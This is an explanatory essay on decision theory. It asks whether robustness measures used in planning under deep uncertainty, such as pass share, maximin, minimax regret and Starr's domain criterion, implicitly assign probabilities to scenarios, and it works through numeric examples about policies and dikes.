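# Whether robustness measures over scenarios assign hidden probabilities

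## Deep uncertainty, scenario sets and how robustness is measured

A robustness measure is a rule for comparing policies when nobody can say with confidence which future will occur. An analyst lists possible futures, works out how each policy would do in each one, and applies the rule to turn the results into one score or ranking. Planners score reservoirs, flood defences and climate policies this way, and people who write about the future of AI also reason from sets of scenarios.

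The method is appealing because it seems to work without probabilities, but critics doubt that it does. Suppose a policy ranks first because it succeeds in eighty futures out of a hundred. Critics say the analyst has treated the hundred futures as equally likely without saying so. Defenders reply that the count describes only the list of futures, and that reporting it makes no claim about how likely they are. Others think any choice of this sort involves some probabilities, so planners should state them. Who is right may depend on the measure, so the arithmetic has to come first.

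### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, the part of the unknown that people can calculate, from uncertainty, the remainder. Luce and Raiffa gave the distinction its textbook form in 1957. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), a philosophical study of decision rules for planners, quotes their definitions. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, each action leads to one of several outcomes, each with a known probability. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are "completely unknown, or not even meaningful".

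That last category is broad. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) proposes a graded scale for it. The mildest grade below certainty is statistical uncertainty, where an analyst can describe the unknowns statistically. Under scenario uncertainty, the analyst can give a range of outcomes but understands the mechanisms too poorly to put a probability on any one of them. Under recognised ignorance, even the scientific basis for writing scenarios is weak. At the bottom of the scale, people are unaware of their own ignorance.

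Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, turned the scale into numbered levels. Choosing a supermarket queue is a Level 2 problem, since past experience gives rough odds. At Level 3 there are a few plausible futures without probabilities, and the book's example of a response is leaving an umbrella in the car in case of rain. At Level 4a there are many plausible futures, and at Level 4b the futures are unknown. Marchau and colleagues reserve "deep" for Level 4, but probabilities are already missing at Level 3, and a planner scoring a policy faces the same difficulty with five written scenarios as with five thousand model runs. For scoring policies, deep uncertainty therefore means that planners can list at least some of the possible futures but do not know or do not agree on their probabilities.

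The research institute RAND defines deep uncertainty more broadly on its web page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, to include cases where experts or stakeholders may not agree on how the system works or how to value the outcomes. Those disagreements matter in practice, but the dispute over hidden probabilities concerns only likelihoods, and it arises even when everyone accepts the model and wants the same outcomes.

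Likelihoods can be missing because nobody has the data or theory to support a figure, or because every party has a figure and the figures conflict. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the measures by water and policy researchers, counts both as deep uncertainty. The distinction matters because a committee whose members hold five incompatible forecasts has probabilities but no agreement on them. Both kinds occur in climate policy. Marchau and colleagues report that many researchers think the uncertainty about emissions is too great for any reliable distribution over future climates, while others object that if experts decline to supply probabilities, non-experts will supply worse ones.

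### From one forecast to many futures

McPhail and colleagues write that environmental planners used to make a best guess about the future and test small variations around it. They think this approach has become untenable over horizons of 70 to 100 years, because climate, technology, economies and politics all shift together.

Marchau and colleagues use the Channel Tunnel as a cautionary case. Most forecasts of passenger traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast, with devastating consequences for the project's finances. The case shows the risk of basing a large investment on a single projection without asking how the project would fare if that projection were wrong, though one failed forecast does not show that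 forecasting is hopeless.

Scenario planning was an early remedy. Its practitioners write a few contrasting stories about the future, often only two or three to keep the exercise manageable, and check a plan against each. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000, replaces these stories with many computer runs. Lempert (2025) restates its purpose in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions".

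In an early application from 2000, Robalino and Lempert asked when government subsidies for energy-efficient technology are a useful addition to a carbon tax. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert first built a model in which varied simulated agents make decisions about energy, and those decisions affect the economy and the agents' later behaviour. They then chose three policies to compare: a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and both together.

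Robalino and Lempert next set ranges for the inputs. Some inputs have well-established values, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon in the atmosphere, at 280 parts per million. For others the evidence supports only an interval, such as 0 to 0.1 for the elasticity of economic growth with respect to the cost of energy. There were far too many possible combinations of inputs to run, so they used a search algorithm to find 1,611 that could represent the rest. To keep the analysis tractable, they varied only the five most decision-relevant inputs and held the others at their mean values. They ran the policies in each resulting future and recorded how far each policy fell short of the best one.

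In the last part of an RDM study, analysts search the runs for the conditions that separate a policy's successes from its failures, a step known as scenario discovery. Robalino and Lempert found that the combined policy can do better than the tax alone if agents' preferences differ and either the new technologies offer increasing returns to scale or agents can learn about them by adopting them. The analysts then go back to the full range of inputs to look for counterexamples, and may revise the policies and start again. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents the procedure as a cycle that continues until the decision makers settle on a robust policy.

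These steps do not require anyone to state a probability. But an interval from 0 to 0.1 does not specify where the true value lies within it, and the analyst still has to choose which values to run. Any later count of successes covers only the futures the analyst chose.

RDM's developers do not always want such a count to determine the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad quote Lempert and his co-authors, who wrote in 2006 that RDM "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision makers to consider. They also show that the same researchers recommend a standard for choosing, called robust satisficing. To satisfice is to accept what is good enough rather than insist on the best. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe the robust version as a search for the option that gives a good enough outcome "under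 the widest set of circumstances". The circumstances may be futures or, in a more elaborate version, probability distributions over futures. Either version requires a way to judge whether one set of circumstances is wider than another.

### The three operations

McPhail and colleagues examined eleven robustness measures and found that computing any of them involves the same three operations in the same order. Here f(x, s) is the result of policy x in future s, and S is the scenario set, made up of futures s₁ to sₙ. The operations reduce a policy's n results to one number, R(x, S).

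The first operation transforms each result. The analyst may leave the result as it is, convert it into regret (how much worse the policy does in that future than the best policy for that future), or replace it with 1 if it meets a threshold and 0 if it does not. The second operation selects all of the futures, a few, or only one. The third combines the selected values, for example by taking their mean. If the analyst has selected only one future, its value is the score.

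An invented example with three policies and five futures shows the differences. Payoffs are in points, where more is better and 50 counts as good enough.

| Policy | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

Policy A does acceptably in nearly every future but very badly in F5. Policy B is mediocre but completely dependable. Policy C is excellent in two futures and falls short in the other three. If one policy did better than another in every future, no measure discussed here could rank it lower, but no policy has that advantage. Head-to-head comparisons don't help either, because C beats A in three of the five futures, A beats B in four, and B beats C in three, which forms a cycle. The planner needs another rule, and five are in common use.

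The *pass share* is the fraction of futures in which a policy meets the threshold. The analyst turns each payoff into a 1 or a 0, keeps all the futures, and takes the mean:

pass share of x = (1/n) × (number of futures in which f(x, s) ≥ 50)

Policy A passes in four futures of five, C in two, and B in none.

The *mean* differs from the pass share only in the first operation, where the analyst leaves the payoffs unchanged. Averaging them gives C 58 points, A 50 and B 45. A planner who ranks policies by their mean is following the Laplace rule, which is to treat all listed futures as equally likely and choose the policy with the highest expected value.

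Under *maximin* the analyst compares only the worst result of each policy and prefers the policy whose worst result is best. The worst results are 10 for A, 45 for B and 30 for C, so the analyst prefers B.

*Minimax regret* needs one more step. The best available payoffs in the five futures are 90, 90, 60, 60 and 45. Subtracting each policy's payoffs from these gives its regrets:

| Regret | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | Largest |
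|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

The analyst compares the largest regret of each policy and prefers policy C, whose largest regret of 20 is the smallest. Policy B, the most cautious choice under maximin, ranks last because a planner who chose it would give up 45 points in F1 or F2.

The *Hurwicz rule* is a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The analyst keeps the best and the worst result of each policy and combines them with a weight α, between 0 and 1, that the decision maker chooses:

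Hurwicz score of x = α × (best result) + (1 − α) × (worst result)

Policy A scores 10 + 50α, B scores 45 regardless of α, and C scores 30 + 60α. B therefore scores highest if α is below one quarter, and C scores highest if it is above. A never scores highest, because C's best and worst results are both better than A's.

| Measure | Transform | Futures kept | Combine | A | B | C | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
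| Pass share | 1 or 0 | all | mean | 4/5 | 0 | 2/5 | A |
| Mean | none | all | mean | 50 | 45 | 58 | C |
| Maximin | none | worst | none | 10 | 45 | 30 | B |
| Minimax regret | regret | worst | none | 35 | 45 | 20 | C |
| Hurwicz, α = ½ | none | best and worst | weighted mean | 35 | 45 | 60 | C |

Each of the three policies is the most robust under some respectable definition of robustness. Such disagreements also arise outside this invented example. McPhail and colleagues developed a framework to explain them and tried it on three water-management cases, in Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares five measures on a policy for the European energy system and advises analysts to use several measures together.

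### Where weights could enter

The combining step is the obvious place for a hidden probability. McPhail and colleagues write that measures based on a mean or a sum "effectively assign an equal weighting to different scenarios". They give the Laplace rule as an example and do not mention the pass share, but by their own breakdown the pass share is also a mean over all the futures, so each of the five futures has a weight of one fifth. If an analyst instead put 60 per cent of the weight on F5 and 10 per cent on each of the rest, the weighted mean would be 45 for B, 44 for C and 30 for A, and B would overtake C. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the original, equal weights count as probabilities.

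Selection is less clearly a form of weighting. Keeping one future and dropping four does, in a sense, give the first a weight of one and the others a weight of zero, but the future kept can differ from policy to policy. Under minimax regret, A's score comes from F5, B's from F1 or F2, and C's from F3 or F4. No single set of weights over the five futures produced those three scores, whereas the three means all came from weighting each future by a fifth. The weight α in the Hurwicz rule can also fall on different futures for different policies, because it applies to each policy's best and worst results.

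The choice of transform can change which policy ranks first, even though the transform is applied to one future at a time. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 45 raises B's pass share from zero to five out of five, ahead of A. If the threshold is raised to 61, only C ever passes. Regret also depends on which policies are being compared. Consider a fourth policy with a payoff of 100 in F3 and F4 and zero elsewhere. It would lose on every measure in the table, but adding it raises the best available payoff in F3 and F4 to 100. This increases C's largest regret to 60 and A's only to 40, so A now wins on minimax regret. Neither example involves a change in beliefs about which futures are likely.

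A transform can act like a weight in one way. Some analysts express regret as a fraction of the best payoff available in each future. A loss of 30 points in F1, where the best policy earns 90, then counts as much as a loss of 20 points in F3, where the best policy earns 60. Averaging these fractions ranks the policies as if the analyst had weighted the futures unequally, because regret is divided by a different number in each future.

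McPhail and colleagues present the choice among measures as depending on the decision at hand rather than on beliefs about the future. They recommend a threshold measure for a city that must not run out of water, and regret when the worry is overspending on unneeded infrastructure. For restoring a stream on a fixed budget, the aim may be to maximise the ecological result itself. They tie the selection of futures to the decision maker's aversion to risk and to the severity of failure, with extreme futures deserving more attention when the consequences are worse. This sensible advice gives a planner a reason to prefer maximin without thinking the worst case likely. It is less helpful for the mean, because the analyst must give every listed future some weight and the advice does not say what those weights should be.

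Water planners, including McPhail and colleagues, often use "Starr's domain criterion" to mean the pass share, the fraction of listed futures in which a policy is good enough. The pass share simplifies a measure closer to that name, the volume of the space of plausible futures in which the policy meets the threshold. Starr's own rule is different and uses no threshold. As Mogensen and Thorstad explain, an analyst following it considers probability assignments to the futures and picks the policy that has the highest expected value under the largest share of those assignments. Here, "Starr's domain criterion" refers only to Starr's own rule.

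On the same fifteen payoffs, A ranks first by pass share, B by maximin, and C by both the mean and minimax regret. Which of these rankings depend on an assumption about how likely the futures are?

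## The argument that counting scenarios assigns probabilities

The critics' case is easiest to make against the pass share. Operations researchers who favoured robustness made the connection themselves half a century ago, while studying plans that unfold in stages, where each decision rules out some later options and leaves others open. Gupta and Rosenhead (1968), in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, warned that an investment scheme that looks best on present knowledge can prove poor over the years it takes to carry out. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed a score for the opening decision. As Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, the score is the share of all acceptable long-run outcomes that the decision keeps within reach. If a firm has ten acceptable outcomes and building its first factory in the north leaves seven of them open, that decision scores seven tenths.

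Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta pointed out that this is equivalent to using the Laplace rule, provided that an acceptable outcome has a utility of 1 and any other outcome a utility of 0. (Utility is a number for how much the decision maker values an outcome.)

### A pass share as an expected utility

The same equivalence holds for a policy scored across a set of futures. Let t be the threshold and define the utility of policy x in future s as

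u(x, s) = 1 if f(x, s) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

To find an expected utility, an analyst multiplies the utility in each future by the probability of that future and adds up the results. If there are n equally likely futures, each has a probability of 1/n, so

expected utility of x = (1/n) × [u(x, s₁) + … + u(x, sₙ)] = (number of passes) / n.

The right-hand side is the pass share. The two quantities are equal for every policy, threshold and finite set of futures.

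In the earlier example, a planner who thought the five futures equally likely and cared only about reaching 50 points would choose policy A. It passes in four futures of five, so its expected utility is 0.8, against 0.4 for C and 0 for B. A planner who held the same odds but valued every point would choose C, which averages 58 points to A's 50. To prefer A, the planner also needs a utility function on which 90 points are no better than 50 and 10 points are no worse than 49. Anyone who ranks policies by pass share is therefore acting as if they had assumed both equal odds and this kind of utility function.

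In this example, A comes first entirely because of the assumption about value. C passes only in futures where A also passes, and B never passes, so A's weighted pass share can't fall below C's or B's under any weighting of the five futures. A critic would therefore be wrong to say that A came first in this case because of hidden equal odds.

The odds matter when each of two policies passes in a future where the other fails. Doss-Gollin's university lecture *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (2026) compares three dikes in three sea-level futures. The figures are net benefits in millions of dollars.

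| Dike | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 2 | −6 | 1.7 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.7 |
| High | −2 | 3 | 8 | 3.0 |

With a threshold of 1, the medium dike passes in all three futures, so no change of weights could lower its score. A planner who followed the Laplace rule would still build the high dike. With a threshold of 3, the medium and high dikes tie at two passes out of three. The medium dike fails only if the sea rises a lot, and the high dike fails only if it rises a little. They tie because the analyst has given a high rise and a low rise the same weight, although nobody has compared their likelihoods. If engineers thought a high rise twice as likely as a low one, the high dike would be more likely to pass.

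The critics' argument also holds when the weights are unequal. Rozanov (1975), in *On Optimality Criteria*, gave a more general form of the equivalence, with an arbitrary weighting on the possible values of a system's unknown parameter. Choosing the decision that gives an admissible result over the greatest total weight is the same as maximising expected utility, where utility is 1 if the result is admissible and 0 if it is not. The standard for admissibility can vary with the parameter. A result can count as admissible if it comes within a set distance of the best one available, so the equivalence also covers RDM analysts who count the futures in which a policy has small regret.

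Rozanov added that the weighting need not be a probability distribution, although he thought that in the most interesting cases one could read it as a distribution over the unknown parameter. So the critics' algebra shows what a pass share equals if the weights are probabilities, but critics still have to give a reason for treating them as probabilities.

One reason comes from how analysts use large samples. When a study replaces five written futures with thousands of model runs, the pass share becomes an integral:

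pass share of x = ∫ u(x, s) p(s) ds

Here p(s) is the sampling density, which describes how densely the analyst has placed runs in each region of possible futures. Doss-Gollin illustrates its effect with a single dike and a fixed threshold. An analyst who draws 1,000 values of sea-level rise evenly between 0 and 2 metres gets a score of 0.70. An analyst who concentrates the draws between 0.3 and 0.7 metres gets 0.90 for the same dike and the same sea.

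Both scores describe their samples correctly, but a city deciding whether the dike is robust enough to build has to choose which sample is relevant. It is hard to see how it could do so without asking which values of sea-level rise are more likely. Doss-Gollin concludes that the claim that robustness avoids probabilities is "at best, incomplete". He also recalls Lempert and Schlesinger's complaint in 2000 that, in prediction-based analysis, whoever controls the probability assumptions controls the policy conclusion. If the critics are right, the person who designs the sample has that control too.

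### Starr's domain criterion

A planner might accept all this and therefore refuse to rely on any single probability assignment. Starr's 1966 domain criterion does this by picking the policy that is best under the largest share of assignments. To measure that share, the analyst gives every possible assignment equal weight. Mogensen and Thorstad note that RDM's developers have cited the criterion as an inspiration for robust satisficing.

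Starr acknowledged that this procedure uses probabilities. He described the score as the probability that a randomly drawn assignment will favour a given strategy. The equal weighting is therefore a second-order probability, one assigned to probability assignments rather than to futures. Starr thought this improved on the Laplace rule, which he considered too sensitive to the one assignment it uses. He justified the equal weighting with the principle usually offered for the Laplace rule, that we should treat possibilities alike unless we have a reason to favour one, but he applied it to whole assignments.

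With two futures, the procedure can be done by hand. Suppose X yields 10 in F1 and 0 in F2, Y yields 0 in F1 and 10 in F2, and Z yields 6 in both. Let p be the probability of F1. The expected values are 10p for X, 10(1 − p) for Y and 6 for Z. X has a higher expected value than Z when p is above 0.6, and Y has a higher expected value than Z when p is below 0.4.

| Policy | F1 | F2 | Best when | Share of assignments where best | Expected value at p = ½ | Share of assignments with expected value of at least 5 |
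|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | p > 0.6 | 40% | 5 | 50% |
| Y | 0 | 10 | p < 0.4 | 40% | 5 | 50% |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 0.4 < p < 0.6 | 20% | 6 | 100% |

Starr's criterion ranks X and Y joint first and Z last, while the Laplace rule ranks Z first. A planner who satisfices robustly over assignments with a threshold of 5 also ranks Z first, since its expected value is 6 whatever p is. Starr's criterion is therefore a different rule from Laplace's, even though both involve a uniform probability. It is also an odd way to measure robustness, because it ranks last the only policy whose expected value doesn't depend on p.

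Mogensen and Thorstad explain the oddity by comparing each probability assignment to a voter. Starr's criterion is then like plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite, while robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which each voter supports every option that is good enough. Plurality voting is vulnerable to vote-splitting. In their example, 60 per cent of voters prefer a combined carbon tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If someone adds a second combined policy with a more generous subsidy and those voters split evenly between the two, the tax wins with 40 per cent. The same vote-splitting affects Z. Without Y, Z is best whenever p is below 0.6 and beats X by 60 to 40. Adding Y takes 40 points from Z and none from X.

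Mogensen and Thorstad take this as a strong reason to prefer robust satisficing with a fixed threshold, since a planner can always divide a policy into slightly different versions. I think the change of voting rule clearly helps with the problem of how policies are divided. It doesn't change how scenarios are weighted, though, because the 50 per cent scores for X and Y still come from giving equal stretches of p equal weight.

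That equal weighting can decide the result. Suppose an analyst thinks middling probabilities deserve more weight than extreme ones, so she uses a weight that rises linearly from zero at p = 0 to a peak at p = ½, then falls linearly to zero at p = 1. X and Y are now each best on 32 per cent of the total weight and Z on 36 per cent, so Z wins under the same criterion. Starr's complaint that the Laplace rule is too sensitive to one choice of probabilities also applies to his own rule, which depends on one choice of weights over those probabilities.

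### From "more" and "fewer" to a probability

Starr stated his second-order probability openly. Mogensen and Thorstad object that robust satisficing may need one too, even when its defenders don't mention it. They begin with why robustness is attractive. The philosopher John Broome advised climate planners in 2012 to make their best estimate of the probabilities and maximise expected value. The natural worry is that a policy that is best on that estimate may be poor, or even catastrophic, on other estimates that the evidence also permits.

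But the worry must involve more than another estimate that counts against the policy. If planners could choose only a policy that was best under every permitted assignment, they would often have no options, and X, Y and Z would all be ruled out. All three would be allowed if a policy had to be best under only one assignment. Planners could instead rank policies by their lowest expected value, but then the most pessimistic assignment would determine the ranking. Philosophers sometimes picture a set of probability assignments as a committee whose members each hold a definite forecast. Mogensen and Thorstad object that all these rules let one or two members overrule the rest.

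A defender of robustness wants to say that a policy does badly under more of the permitted assignments than it does well. "More" is hard to make precise here, because there are infinitely many values of p both between 0.6 and 1 and between 0.4 and 0.6, and mathematically neither range contains more values than the other. To call the first range larger, an analyst needs a measure, which is a rule that gives a size to each part of the set. Length is one such measure, and the 40 and 20 per cent in the table are based on it. If the size of the whole set is 1, the measure has the same mathematical form as a probability.

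An analyst doesn't need a measure to say that Z is good enough under every assignment, because "every" means the same thing on any measure. An analyst also doesn't need one when the assignments that favour one policy include all those that favour another. The difficulty arises in comparing policies like X and Y, each of which does well in a region where the other does badly.

Defenders of RDM say that the evidence is too thin to support precise probabilities for the futures. If the measure is a second-order probability, they would also need the same evidence to support precise probabilities for probability assignments. Mogensen and Thorstad find this implausible. They also think there is a strong case that the combination is incoherent, based on an argument in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published 1954).

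Suppose a planner is unsure which probability of F1 her evidence supports, and has second-order probabilities over the candidates. If she learned that the correct figure was 0.3, she ought to be 30 per cent confident in F1. The same goes for any other figure. Since she doesn't know which is correct, her confidence in F1 should be the average of the candidates, each weighted by the probability that it is the correct one:

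P(F1) = Σ (probability that x is the correct figure) × x

If she gives even odds to 0.2 and 0.6, her confidence in F1 is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.4. If she spreads her second-order probability evenly over every value from 0 to 1, the sum becomes an integral:

P(F1) = ∫₀¹ p dp = ½

A bag of biased coins gives the same result. If the biases are spread evenly from "never heads" to "always heads" and someone draws a coin at random, the chance of heads on a single toss is one half. The planner said at first that she had no probability for F1, but the even spread gives her one. With n futures and an even spread over all probability assignments, every future has the same average probability, 1/n. The Laplace rule, which Starr was trying to avoid, uses the same probabilities.

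The collapse is also a problem for Starr's choice between the policies. At p = ½, Z has an expected value of 6, while X and Y each have 5. A planner who follows Starr's criterion rejects Z, even though Z has the highest expected value on the probabilities she is using.

She could object that her two levels of probability are different in kind. *Measuring Uncertainty* describes a reading on which first-order probabilities are objective chances and second-order probabilities are degrees of belief about those chances. This avoids an older objection, that anyone who introduces second-order probabilities has no reason to stop there. But it doesn't prevent the collapse because, as Mogensen and Thorstad note, a similar principle links belief to chance. Someone who knows that a coin has a 30 per cent chance of heads, for example, should be 30 per cent confident of heads. They acknowledge that such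 principles have critics. Kevin Dorst showed in 2019 that the principle about evidence conflicts with some forms of uncertainty about what one's evidence supports. Still, a planner who rejects it has to explain why learning the correct probability of a flood should not settle how confident she is that the flood will happen.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that a defender of robust satisficing could deny that any one probability assignment in the set is the correct one. But they doubt that this reply helps with the more common practice in RDM, where analysts count futures rather than probability assignments. Exactly one state of the world is the true one, and a measure that gives equal weight to each possible state behaves like a uniform probability distribution. In this case they find the charge of implicitly assigning probabilities "harder to evade". The critic doesn't need Savage's argument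 here, because the weights already apply to the futures.

### Ignorance as equal odds

A shorter argument for the same conclusion, popular in informal debate, does not involve measures. If you have no idea which of n outcomes will occur, you have no reason to think any of them more likely than another. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so each is 1/n. On this view, complete ignorance means that the probabilities are equal, and a planner who leaves them unspecified only prevents herself from finishing the calculation.

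Suppose a planner must decide today whether to fund a pilot project and can learn nothing more before then. The project will gain 100 points, gain 40 or lose 50. If these outcomes are treated as equally likely, its expected value is 30 points, and it seems perverse to say that no calculation is possible. Supporters of this argument can agree that it is often better to investigate further, or to warn readers that the 1/n probability is a placeholder. They think these points concern how to use and communicate the figure, not whether there is one.

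The argument is persuasive when there is no evidence at all, but planners usually have a good deal of evidence that points in different directions, and they don't know how to weigh it. Suppose some climate models show wetter summers for a region and others show drier ones, and nobody can score the differences in the models' quality. A planner says she can't tell which is more likely. She then gets a slightly longer rainfall record that weakly favours wetter summers. If she had given wetter summers a probability of exactly 50 per cent before, she should now think them more likely. But she may reasonably say she still can't tell, because the new record is trivial beside the disagreement between the models. In that case, her earlier answer did not mean that the odds were even.

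This is a good reply to the claim that ignorance always amounts to equal odds, but a much weaker defence of the pass share. An analyst who counts the wet and dry futures once each has weighted them equally, and she has less justification for doing so if the evidence is mixed rather than symmetrical.

Another difficulty with 1/n is that it depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. Gustafsson (2022) gives an example in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*. One option pays 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other pays 1 and 7. If the states are equally probable, the first option is worth 5 and the other 4. If the second state is split into two that differ in some irrelevant detail, the payoffs become 8, 2 and 2 against 1, 7 and 7. With a probability of one third for each state, the first option is now worth 4 and the other 5. The ranking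 reverses without any new information about the options.

A continuous quantity may have no natural list of scenarios to count. Suppose demand for water will grow by between 1 and 5 per cent a year, and two analysts would each say that they had assumed nothing about where in that range it will fall. The first treats every growth rate as equally likely, so she puts the probability of growth above 3 per cent at one half. The second treats every doubling time as equally likely. Doubling time is roughly 70 years divided by the percentage rate, so it ranges from 14 to 70 years, and he puts the probability of growth above 3 per cent at only one sixth.

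Many people think this dependence refutes the Laplace rule. Gustafsson thinks the objection also rules out every plausible alternative. His proof starts with two options, one that yields (2, 1) across two states and another that yields (1, 2). If neither state is more probable than the other, the two options are equally good. When the second state is divided in two, the options yield (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). If dividing a state makes no difference, they are still equally good. Gustafsson then adds a third option that yields (2, 2, 1). It differs from (1, 2, 2) only by an exchange of the first and third states, so those two are equally good. If equal goodness is transitive and adding an option doesn't change how the others compare, then (2, 2, 1) is no better than (2, 1, 1). But (2, 2, 1) yields more in one state and no less in any, so it should be better. Gustafsson concludes that we should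 give up the assumption that dividing a state makes no difference.

Some rules do keep that assumption, but they have a different fault. Maximin treats (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1) as equally good because the worst result of each is 1, so a planner who follows it has no reason to take the extra point. Gustafsson finds the same fault in the Hurwicz rule and in minimax regret. He considers whether one way of dividing states might be privileged, such as separating two states whenever some possible act would turn out differently in them, but he expects that this would create an enormous number of states. The Laplace rule is therefore no worse off than its plausible rivals, but its supporters still can't say which n is right.

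The pass share has the same dependence, and here it supports the critics. In Doss-Gollin's example, the medium and high dikes tied at a threshold of 3. Suppose the analyst lists "high rise" and "very high rise" separately, with the same payoffs in each. The high dike then passes in three of four futures and the medium dike in two, which breaks the tie. If the city builds the high dike because of the new score, it has changed its decision without learning anything about the sea, the dikes or their costs. Only the weight of a large rise in sea level in the comparison has changed. A defender can still say that the new score correctly describes the new list.

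## The argument that a count of scenarios is not a probability

A defender can correctly say that a pass share only describes a list of scenarios, but planners calculate it to help them choose a policy. If the score is to guide that choice, defenders have to explain what the equal weights are, since they deny that the weights are probabilities.

### When a measure is a probability

A measure can have the mathematical form of a probability without being one. Shares of land have this form, but covering 30 per cent of a country does not give a province a 30 per cent chance of anything. The share becomes a probability only if somebody drops a pin on the map at random, because the pin must then land in exactly one province.

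Mathematicians call a set of alternatives a sample space if exactly one of them comes true. Mogensen and Thorstad use this idea to answer an objection they raise to robust satisficing. Their answer applies when analysts judge a policy across a set of probability assignments. A measure over those assignments is a second-order probability only if exactly one of them is correct, and a defender of robust satisficing can deny that any of them is.

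The philosopher James M. Joyce holds that even a perfectly rational person would sometimes have no exact degree of confidence. He disagrees with those who think that evidence always supports an exact degree, even if humans are too limited to work it out. He wrote in 2010 that the data are often "incomplete, imprecise, or equivocal", and that opinions should often be the same. On his view, if the evidence supports any probability of a flood from 0.2 to 0.6, the right opinion is the whole range, and no exact probability is hidden within it.

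Joyce's view blocks Savage's argument for collapsing two levels of probability into one. If no figure in the range is a candidate for the correct probability, a planner has no probabilities with which to weight the figures, so she cannot average them. She can say that a policy does well enough under half of the permitted assignments and, without contradicting herself, refuse to say how likely the flood is.

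The reply answers the charge of incoherence but removes the obvious reason to care about the measure. If the size of a region is not the probability that the truth lies in it, why should a planner prefer a policy that does well in a larger region? Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that some readers will suspect that the measure appeals to us only because we tacitly treat the set of scenarios as a sample space.

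Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that RDM's developers make the reply hard to use. Lempert, Popper and Bankes wrote in 2003 that there is "simply no way of knowing the likelihood" of the events that may shape the long-term future, and other researchers in the field routinely call the probabilities "unknown". Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this wording suggests that one unknown assignment in the set is correct, in which case the set is a sample space after all.

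The word "unknown" is accurate for some quantities, though a defender could stop using it. In a stable climate, a river has a yearly chance of rising above a given height, and a long enough record would reveal it. An engineer with thirty years of data is choosing among candidate figures, exactly one of which is right. Joyce's view fits better where there may be no such figure, as with the chance that a legislature will keep a carbon tax for forty years. Many long-term plans depend on both kinds of quantity.

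The other limit that Mogensen and Thorstad concede is more serious because it affects the usual practice in RDM, counting futures. Exactly one future will happen, so the futures form a sample space. Robalino and Lempert chose their 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent a larger space of possibilities, so each combination stands for the possibilities near it, even though no real economy will match it exactly. A count gives all of these neighbourhoods equal weight.

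Three written stories about energy demand may overlap, and the real future may resemble none of them. They are therefore not a sample space, and the share of them in which a policy succeeds is not a probability. But then it is also unclear why success in two of the three should be a reason to choose that policy.

### Votes instead of odds

An analogy with voting gives a reason, unrelated to likelihood, to prefer policies with wide support. A candidate with 60 per cent of the vote takes office because more people accept her than accept her rivals, not because she has a 60 per cent chance of being the best candidate. If we treat probability assignments as voters, as Mogensen and Thorstad do, a planner can prefer the policy that is good enough under the largest share of those assignments without claiming that it will probably succeed.

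They use the analogy mainly to decide which version of robustness is best. Their example of a carbon tax beating two similar hybrid policies with 40 per cent of the vote shows why approval voting is better than plurality voting. They make the point precise with the economist Amartya Sen's condition α, which requires a winning option to still win if another option leaves the ballot, so a new option can't turn an existing loser into the winner. Approval voting meets this condition if each voter's standard of approval stays fixed. But RDM analysts usually define "good enough" by regret, which depends on which policies are available.

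The earlier example with five futures shows what can go wrong when futures are treated as voters. Suppose a policy passes in a future if its regret there is at most 30 points. Someone then proposes policy D, which yields 75 points in F3 and F4 and 0 in the others.

| Policy | Futures passed before D | Futures passed after D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 3 |
| D | – | 2 |

D comes last, but adding it makes A overtake C. With a fixed pass mark of 50 points, A passes in four futures and C in two, with or without D.

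Lempert, Popper and Bankes used regret because decision makers want strategies that will not look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think the spoiler problem matters much more than this. They add that regret is a poor standard where the aim is to avoid catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if we learned that no policy could have prevented it. Yet no policy would have any regret, because every policy would have led to the same result.

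Even with a fixed threshold, an analyst must decide how large each part of the electorate is. In an election, each person has one vote because each has an equal claim to a say, but probability assignments have no such claim. They also form a continuum, so the analyst cannot count them until she chooses a scale. Mogensen and Thorstad recognise that doubts about the measure are the main obstacle to the analogy, and they answer with the sample-space reply. That reply explains only why the measure need not be a probability, and leaves the analyst to choose which measure to use.

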